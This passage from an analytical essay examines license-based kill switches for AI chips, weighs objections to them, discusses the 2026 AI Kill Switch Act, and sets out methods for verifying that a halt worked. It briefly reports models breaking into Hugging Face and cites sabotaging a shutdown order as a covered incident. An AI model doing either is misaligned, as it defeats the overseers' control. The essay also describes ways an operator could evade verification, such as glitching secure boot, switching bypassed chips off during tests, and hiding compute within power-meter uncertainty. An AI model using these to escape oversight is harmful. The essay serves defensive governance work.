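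If every state has a veto, any one of them can lock every chip by refusing to sign a renewal before the current permission expires. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could use this threat to extract concessions. A state that had secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign, disabling everyone else's chips while its own kept running. They propose requiring unanimity for new rules but letting a majority, or even a single state, extend the existing ones.

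Letting a single state grant extensions creates the opposite danger, that a state could agree to stricter rules but secretly extend the old ones and keep using them in some of its own data centers. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each signing key inside a secure device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting permissions. They leave the details to further research.

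They also describe an arrangement meant to prevent abuse, in which chips can run with a license from any one of several major states. No state could then disable another's chips unless all the signers agreed. This arrangement, shown in the first row of the table, gives the weakest halt because a single dissenting state could keep the whole fleet running.

The best quorum therefore depends on whether a wrongful shutdown or a failure to stop would be worse. A treaty against dangerous training might require all five signatures to keep the chips running, so that any state that saw a danger could stop them at once. For chips that run hospitals' software, requiring only two of the five would be safer. Requiring three is a compromise, but it slows an emergency stop, because the chips keep computing while an alarmed state persuades two others to withhold their signatures.

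### Stolen and destroyed keys

A thief who copies a signing key can issue unlimited valid licenses. Petrie recommends keeping keys behind strict physical access controls in hardware security modules, devices that sign messages without revealing the key. A quorum adds protection because the thief has to steal keys from several organizations.

A stolen key would be hard to replace. In the security-block design, nobody can change the public key after the chip leaves the factory. In the firmware design, the maker could issue an update with a new key, but a chip owner who had the stolen key would have no reason to install the update.

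Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. If each key covered 1,000 of the 100,000 H100s, one stolen key would free 1,000 chips, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in 11.6 days, compared with 2 hours and 47 minutes for all 100,000. Keeping each key within the 130-chip limit for a 90-day halt would take about 770 keys. These would be easy to generate but harder to store separately, and one break-in could expose them all if they were kept in the same building. Wiring a different public key into each batch would also complicate manufacturing.

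If the private key used to sign licenses is destroyed, no one can issue new ones, and every chip that depends on that key stops when its current license runs out. If the matching public key is stored in firmware, the maker could probably rescue the chips with an update. If it is wired into the circuit, the chips stop permanently. Losing 100,000 H100s this way would destroy about $3.1 billion of hardware at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each.

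To protect against this, Petrie proposes keeping several encrypted backups in different places. Each backup also gives a thief another target, so five full copies of one key offer the same tradeoff as the one-out-of-five rule. With five separate keys and a quorum of three, the system survives the theft or loss of any two keys. It could also survive a fire at one site without backup copies.

### The case against kill switches

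In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA calls a built-in kill switch "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It argues that secure systems use many layers of protection to avoid a single point of failure, and that a kill switch deliberately creates one. The company notes that its chips are used in products such as CT scanners and air-traffic radar. It also objects that the owner would lose control, as if a car dealer had kept a remote control for the parking brake.

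Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications, but the government could obtain keys to decode them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and it made users trust their systems less. The comparison fits in that both schemes depend on a few people guarding very valuable keys. But a license only has to let a chip run, so the authority doesn't need to see any of the owner's data.

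The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, objects to the controls mainly on commercial and diplomatic grounds. Castro's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* responds to the RAND and CNAS reports of January 2024. Castro argues that the controls would make American chips more expensive and less competitive without adding anything customers want, and that export restrictions already hurt American chipmakers by diverting revenue to foreign competitors. Castro considers RAND's Fixed Set, which limits how many chips can work together, much less controversial than licensing.

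Supporters of chip controls have answers to some of these concerns. Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement only on specialized AI chips and use it only against genuine threats to international security. Such a narrow rule could exempt the chips in scanners and game consoles, but it would not fully protect hospitals or airports that rent computing from a data center, because a halt there could stop their work too.

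An open design would address the objection that chips could contain secret back doors. Aarne and Petrie point to OpenTitan and Caliptra, two security-chip designs that anyone can inspect. They concede that experts might still miss a subtle weakness, and mention speculation that the NSA planted such weaknesses in two American encryption standards. For states that distrust each other, they suggest putting two security processors on each chip, one from each side, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. Neither side could then secretly approve forbidden work, but either could still stop the chip by changing its own processor's output.

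Separate keys and a quorum largely remove the keys as the single point of failure that worries Nvidia, but they do not protect against a flaw in the license check, which all chips of a given model share. Backup channels such as satellite links and couriers help when a network fails, but not when an owner's signer refuses to sign.

A compute control has to work even when the chip's owner objects, so no safeguard can satisfy Nvidia's demand for user consent. If a chip accepts new rules after sale, no one can guarantee that its controls will keep a narrow purpose. Petrie and colleagues think it would be difficult to write permanent firmware that rules out future kill switches, partly because a kill switch is hard to define precisely. To reassure owners, they suggest using the hardware only to verify what chips have done, with no forced updates, but it could then no longer be used to halt computation.

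Castro's objection about cost is unresolved. Aarne and Petrie give 5 percent as an example of the added cost, or 10 percent if each side supplies its own parts, but neither figure comes from a working product.

### Buyers abroad

These replies barely address foreign buyers' fear that the US government could switch off their data centers. Castro notes that American officials have worried about China remotely disabling cranes in US ports and connected cars on US roads, and expects even close allies to have the same worry about American chips. Ansari considers this political problem, rather than any technical one, the main obstacle to remote shutdown.

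Joint signing could help, but only by weakening someone's power to order a stop. Suppose that chips in India accept a license signed by either the United States or India. This would protect India from a cutoff by Washington, but Washington would need India's agreement to stop any of the chips, including those smuggled to China. If the chips needed both signatures, either government could stop them, and India would be right to fear a cutoff. If India were one of five signers and a license needed three signatures, Washington could not stop India's chips as long as two other signers sided with India.

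Another way to reassure buyers is to guarantee some computing that no authority can withdraw. Aarne and Petrie suggest always allowing small clusters to run anything, and larger ones to run models already approved as safe. They compare this to a bill of rights, but expect it to be very hard to build into early versions. Any guarantee would also increase the amount of computing the chips could still do during a halt.

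### The AI Kill Switch Act

A US bill would let a national regulator order a stop but would leave the switch with the AI company. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. If an H100 rented for $2.50 an hour, $100 million would buy up to 1.4×10^26 FLOP, and lower prices would buy more. The company would also have to offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A lawyer quoted in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* expects few companies to qualify. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt,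 and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could revise the definitions every year.

Covered companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop a model from answering requests and shut it down. DHS could order any of these steps after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown order or causing at least ten deaths. DHS could also order milder measures, such as slowing the model down. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

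The bill sets no requirements for chips, their firmware or their makers. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, and that DHS would have no direct access to its servers. DHS would check afterwards, through audits, operating data or inspections. The company would have to act "as soon as practicable", which sets no maximum delay and so doesn't limit how much computing could happen before it acts. It would also have to preserve the model's weights, so the model could be restarted later.

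Some provisions address wrongful shutdown. The order must be proportionate to the incident, and DHS must report it to Congress. A company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS then has five days to answer. The order stays in force meanwhile, so a company could wait up to a week for a first answer. The company could also appeal to a federal court.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the power is far more likely to be misused than to stop an emergency, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He also fears that companies would do the minimum the law required instead of competing on safety. The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began in a structured test of an unreleased model, while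 the bill excludes incidents in such tests and covers only systems offered to others.

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but Crowell & Moring expects divided government to keep the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

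## Evidence that the chips would stop

Refineries and chemical plants have automatic systems that shut down a process when it becomes dangerous. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) use these systems to introduce the idea of an AI shutdown. They advise officials who order one to ask how anyone will verify it. Evidence that would satisfy a refinery's safety engineer may not satisfy a treaty partner, because the owner of an AI chip, unlike the owner of a refinery, may want the shutdown to fail.

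The claim that a license-based halt has worked depends on five premises:

1. The design stops any chip that has no valid license.
2. The factory built the chips to that design.
3. Nobody has altered the installed chips.
4. No usable licenses remain.
5. No other chips are doing the forbidden work.

If any one of these five premises is false, computing may continue. The chance that the claim is wrong is therefore at most the sum of the chances that each premise is wrong. An authority that wants 95 percent confidence in the halt and divides the risk equally can accept only a 1 percent chance of error in each premise.

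### Proving that the design stops

Engineers can prove mathematically that a circuit or program always obeys a stated rule. For a license check, the rule could be

work done ≤ total allowance of the valid licenses accepted

The proof covers every possible sequence of licenses, restarts and operations, including those no tester would think to try, and a computer can check it. The check would expose an error such as adding a license's allowance before recording the license as used. Petrie's firmware design avoids this error.

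Lawfare describes this as an advantage of code over human inspectors, because all sides can examine a program down to the last byte and prove that it does its job. The advantage is greatest for small designs such as Petrie's security blocks, which contain far less to check than a whole AI chip. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be open source partly to allow this kind of examination, and they expect firmware to be harder to audit on a chip whose design is secret.

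A proof covers only the rule someone has written down. The rule above, for instance, does not forbid stockpiling valid licenses in a security block, so the designers would have to add a maximum allowance as a second rule and prove that too.

Proofs also assume that the circuit behaves as its designers intended. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone replaces a chip's firmware and then disturbs the voltage at the moment secure boot checks the new firmware's signature. On a chip without protection against this, the check can wrongly pass even if its logic is correct.

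A chipmaker can hire outside testers to look for attacks like this one, or offer a bug bounty, a reward for anyone who reports a flaw. A successful attack shows that the design is unsafe, but if the testers fail, the chipmaker knows only that they could not defeat it with the time and equipment they had. Petrie's blocks are meant to resist a secret project with $1 billion to spend, so an unclaimed $1 million prize would be weak evidence that they can. A state that found a flaw could also forgo the reward and keep the flaw secret for use during a real halt.

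### Comparing the finished chips with the design

A perfect design doesn't help if the factory secretly adds a wire that bypasses the license check. Petrie proposes auditing the final layout, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and imaging their circuits. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country could do this work under strict security to protect the chipmaker's secrets.

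How much examiners can learn from a sample depends on how the factory made the change. Factories print each layer of a chip through a mask, which works like a stencil. A change to the mask affects every chip printed with it, so imaging one chip could reveal it. But if the factory altered only some chips, examiners could image 3,000 out of a million, find nothing wrong, and still be unable to rule out 1,000 altered ones. Imaging also destroys the chips, and 3,000 H100s would cost about $93 million at 2025 prices.

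Petrie and Aarne point out that putting the control on the same piece of silicon as the AI chip would make it harder to alter only some of the chips, because one mask would print both. If the control is a separate part, a supplier can divert some of the AI chips before anyone attaches it.

To recognize a change, the examiners would also have to compare images of billions of transistors with the engineers' written description of the circuit. Mauricio Baker and colleagues list this comparison as an unsolved research problem in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

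### Attestation and the license ledger

Once the chips are installed, attestation can show which firmware each one runs and which licenses it has used. Attestation costs almost nothing per chip, so the authority can check every chip instead of a sample and immediately identify any with outdated firmware.

A signed statement is only as trustworthy as the chip's key, and Scher and Thiergart consider it unclear whether current chips protect their keys against physical attack. The statement also describes the firmware but not the wiring. If an owner cut the connection between the license check and the circuit that stops the chip, the statement would still show the correct firmware, even though the check could no longer stop the chip.

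For these reasons, MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* requires physical security rather than relying on signing keys or seals alone. Guards and inspectors would make sure that the equipment is installed and wired correctly, without having to examine the silicon in detail.

Signed statements can also help show that no usable licenses remain. The authority can keep a ledger in which

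licenses outstanding = licenses signed − licenses used up − licenses expired unused

If the issuer has signed 500,000 licenses, the chips report using 480,000, and another 5,000 have expired, then 15,000 are outstanding. If each matched Petrie's sample license, which allows up to 5.4×10^20 FLOP on an H100, the outstanding licenses would permit up to 8.1×10^24 FLOP.

A dishonest official, or a thief with the signing key, could issue licenses that never appear in the ledger. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore say that verification depends on whether a trusted authority controls renewals. Aarne and Petrie's idea of a signing device that numbers everything it signs would help, because a gap in the numbers would reveal a missing entry.

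### Withholding licenses from randomly chosen chips

The most direct test is to let the licenses of some chips run out and see whether the chips stop. The authority would choose the chips at random by serial number and measure from outside whether they were still computing.

If the authority tests n chips and all of them stop, some of the untested ones may still be faulty. The highest failure rate p that is consistent with this result at 95 percent confidence comes from

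(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If the failure rate were any higher, the chance of every test succeeding would be less than 5 percent. The table applies this to a million H100s. The lower rows include a small correction because their tests cover a noticeable share of the fleet.

| Chips tested, all of which stop | Chips that may still fail to stop | What those chips can do in a year |
|---|---|---|
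| 300 | 10,000 | 3×10^26 FLOP |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 3×10^25 FLOP |
| 30,000 | 100 | 3×10^24 FLOP |
| 90,000 | 32 | 10^24 FLOP |

After 3,000 successful tests, the authority can be confident that at least 99.9 percent of the chips would stop. The other 0.1 percent could still perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, three times the EU's threshold. Keeping the total below 10^24 FLOP takes about 90,000 tests, or about 134,000 if the authority wants 99 percent confidence because the other four premises also carry some risk. These figures all assume that no test fails. If one of the 3,000 tested chips kept running, the number that might fail across the fleet would rise from 1,000 to about 1,600.

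Testing 90,000 chips by stopping each for an hour would use about 0.001 percent of a million-chip fleet's annual computing time. But the chips in a large training run depend on one another, so stopping one can interrupt thousands.

Testing whole racks would cause fewer interruptions, but it could miss failures concentrated in one place. If all 32 faulty chips were in a single rack of 72, testing 90,000 chips individually would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Testing the same number of chips as 1,250 whole racks would have only a 9 percent chance of including that rack.

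### How an operator could pass every test

The sampling calculation is valid only if the authority chooses which chips to test. If the operator chose, it would offer chips that stop, and the authority would learn nothing about the others, even from 90,000 successful tests.

An operator can also indirectly influence which chips are tested. If 1 percent of a million chips were always out for repair and the authority skipped them, 10,000 chips would escape testing, and together they could perform 3×10^26 FLOP in a year. The authority would therefore have to count every missing chip as a failure. Baker and colleagues cite a precedent in nuclear inspection, where a refusal to cooperate can be presumed to indicate a violation. Chip identity matters too, because an operator who had copied the keys of several bypassed chips could use one working chip to pass the test for all of them.

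A more serious problem, which random selection doesn't solve, is that an owner who has bypassed a chip's control can switch the chip off during the test. The owner knows when a license has failed to arrive, so every bypassed chip can pass the test and then keep running in a real halt. Volkswagen's cars similarly ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

Withheld-license tests are therefore good evidence about accidental failures, such as a faulty meter, but very weak evidence about tampering. They would also miss a firmware flaw that an owner was saving to remove the limits on the whole fleet at once. To find tampering, inspectors would have to examine the hardware of the chosen chips. The figures in the table also apply to these examinations, provided they never miss a bypass. If each examination destroyed the chip, 90,000 examinations would cost about $2.8 billion.

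### What a power meter can miss

Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the data center's power supply gives evidence that does not come from the owner's chips. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much computation an operator could hide from such a meter, assuming the meter is perfect.

The energy a chip uses per operation varies with the number format, the values being multiplied, where the data is stored and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator could exploit this by declaring a job, running it as efficiently as possible, and using the saved energy for secret work. The total energy use would look like that of a less efficient run of the declared job alone.

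Kimpson and colleagues measured the range of these energy requirements on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work can use a faster format, such as 8-bit integers.

A real operator might not be able to reach all the extremes in that worst case at once, but a schedule designed to use the same energy as honest work still hid at least 41 percent. The share fell to 5.9 percent when the verifier had the most help, including the ability to repeat the declared work under the same operating conditions. If that share held for 100,000 H100s, they could hide 4.6×10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

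A complete halt is much easier to check, as their formula for the energy limit shows. In words, it is

hidden work ≤ (declared work × uncertainty in its energy per operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) / lowest energy per hidden operation

During a halt, the declared work is zero, so only the uncertainty about overhead remains. Overhead is the energy used for everything except computing, such as cooling and keeping idle chips switched on.

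According to Scher and Thiergart, 100,000 H100s and their servers draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. If the halted chips stayed switched on and the site drew 10 megawatts, inspectors who knew the expected draw only to within 5 percent could miss 500 kilowatts of extra use. That is enough to run about 385 H100s, which could perform 3×10^24 FLOP in 90 days. If the chips were switched off and the site drew only 20 kilowatts for lights and cameras, all of that power could run no more than 15 H100s, which could perform 1.2×10^23 FLOP in the same period. An operator could do more computation with the same power by using 8-bit arithmetic or lowering the voltage, so inspectors would need to allow a safety margin.

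If a halt allows some kinds of work to continue, inspectors must determine what the chips are doing as well as how much. Ansari cites programs that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy from measurements such as power and network use, in data centers where nobody was trying to disguise the work. As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms. Researchers have since begun to record harder cases. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites measurements of the current drawn by Nvidia H200s that include episodes of training hidden in supposedly ordinary use of a model.

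### Hidden generators, cameras and network taps

A meter on the main supply misses power from any other source. Scher and Thiergart note that some aircraft carriers' reactors produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a state might secretly power even a large cluster. Running 130 H100s, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, takes only about 170 kilowatts. A diesel generator could supply that by burning more than 1,000 liters of fuel a day. Inspectors could look for the fuel deliveries, exhaust and heat, which may be easier to find than the electricity.

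Cameras inside the building can show whether anyone adds, removes or opens a chip. Guards and cameras at the gates can monitor everything that enters or leaves, as US and Soviet inspectors did at missile factories under nuclear arms treaties. Scher and Thiergart think that a license in the firmware of today's chips is very unlikely to withstand a state, but that cameras and other ways to detect tampering might make it effective. Cameras cannot reveal changes made before the cameras were installed, or show whether a sealed server is computing.

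Network taps, which copy the data passing between machines, could help with sealed servers. A halted chip needs to exchange only license messages and attestations, so heavy traffic would show that the halt had failed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture all of a cluster's traffic in a way both sides can trust, but offers only a schematic design. A lack of traffic would not prove that the chips had stopped, because a server can work for a long time on data it already has.

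### Unplugging the chips

Cutting the power is the simplest way to stop a chip, and the easiest to verify. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, says in USA TODAY's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that shutting down a single building or data center "could be trivially easy". According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could confirm the shutdown from the site's power draw, what they know about its backup generators, and perhaps thermal images. If only some chips had to stop, the owner could take them out of their racks and stack them on a table in front of a camera.

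An unplugged chip cannot compute, whatever flaws its firmware has and however many licenses its owner has saved. The inspectors need to show only that the declared chips have no power and that no other chips are running. They don't need evidence about the design, the factory or the signing keys.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of proposed AI agreements, treats a complete shutdown as the reliable fallback when other checks leave doubt. The chips would already be in monitored buildings, where an operator can cut the power to all of them from a single point. Before a complete shutdown, inspectors could have the owner switch off only the hardware they could not check, and continuously verify that it stayed off.

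Unplugging the chips requires the owner's cooperation or someone with the power to enter the building. It can't stop a smuggled chip whose location is unknown, whereas a license requirement could if the chip had a working control. The owner can also plug the chips back in when no one is watching. Because unplugging stops everything in the building, Scher and Thiergart advise against keeping AI chips in the same data center as other important computers.

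They rated the feasibility of many such measures in November 2024. The times cover both design and introduction.

| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unplugging a data center | High | Less than 1 year |
| Monitoring a site's perimeter and gates | High | Less than 2 years |
| Chips that show signs of tampering | High | 1–5 years |
| Firmware licenses on current chips | Medium | 1–3 years |
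| Chips that disable themselves if tampered with | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Medium | 2–5 years |

"High" means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the measure needs some new technology, which fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. For these ratings, Scher and Thiergart assume political will comparable to the US response to the September 11 attacks, and thousands of people available to implement the measures. They call these "very optimistic assumptions" and have little confidence in most of the estimates.

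The estimate of one to three years assumed a kind of effort that no government has made, so the continuing lack of a working firmware license doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. The order in which the measures would be ready is more informative than the estimated times. Governments that allow inspectors into each other's data centers could verify a halt long before anyone had built a chip that could be trusted to stop by itself.

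### Evidence about other chips

Testing the covered chips cannot show that no other chips are running. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an agreement to fail as violations require less computation. Using data from Epoch AI, they count 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have matched 15.7 million to the companies that own them. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers accounts for only 15 percent of the chips, although it was never meant to include smaller sites.

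Satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site just below that size could perform 7.8×10^25 FLOP in 90 days, 78 times the limit of 10^24. Smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer public records, which makes the other ways of finding them less effective too.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues, whose report draws on 18 interviews with experts, propose six largely independent ways to verify an agreement:

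- security features in the chips
- network taps
- sensors such as power meters
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They argue that any one of these, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a cheating state would have to defeat all six.

The benefit depends on how independent the layers are. If each had a 20 percent chance of missing a violation, and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss it about once in 16,000 cases. But a secret data center would have no approved chips, taps or sensors. Only the three layers that rely on people would remain, and all three would miss it about once in 125 cases. Their failures would also be related, because a small and loyal staff would be less likely to produce a whistleblower, give themselves away in an interview or leak secrets to a spy.

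Baker and colleagues designed the layers to detect the use of thousands of chips for several months, so the layers could work as intended and still miss 130 H100s. They would be better suited to detecting a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP than to keeping computation below 10^24 FLOP during a halt.

The layers that rely on people could start soonest, because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. To speed up that progress, they recommend pilot programs and attacks by independent testers.

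### What anyone has demonstrated

The license designs exist only on paper, and the Princeton team tested its throttling circuits in simulation. The working hardware, such as the power-measuring prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention, mostly measures or checks what chips do. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot system that Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building with network taps on a rack of H200s. It is meant to verify declared work by repeating it. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected a program together and then ran it on private data from more than one organization. A similar method could let rival states check each other's records while keeping those records private. None of these projects tests whether a chip stops when its license runs out.

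No one has published a test, even a small laboratory one, of whether AI chips stop when their license is withheld. There is also no public record of a real shutdown. In *'Kill switch'* (November 2026), Sharma found no widely documented case of a company such as Nvidia, AMD or Intel acknowledging that it had remotely disabled customers' chips over export violations.

The closest thing to a drill was a trial in London in December 2025, intended to help the electricity grid. Over five days, the organizers sent requests to cut power use to a cluster of 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs in a data center owned by the cloud company Nebius. Software from the startup Emerald AI decided which jobs to slow down. EPRI, an electricity research institute that took part, counts 22 live events, some without warning. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* counts more than 200 simulated events,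 probably because it counts each power target separately.

NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* reports that the cluster met every target and cut its power by about 30 percent within 40 seconds in the emergency tests. By the same calculation as for withheld licenses, 22 successes out of 22 are consistent with a failure rate of up to 13 percent. Two hundred successes would lower that limit to 1.5 percent, but all the successes came from one cluster running one company's software, so they are weak evidence about other sites.

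The trial shows that outsiders can send unannounced orders to a working AI cluster and measure its response within seconds, as a withheld-license test would require. But the operator was cooperating. The software also slowed only the flexible jobs and left the high-priority ones running at full speed, whereas a license test would have to stop both.
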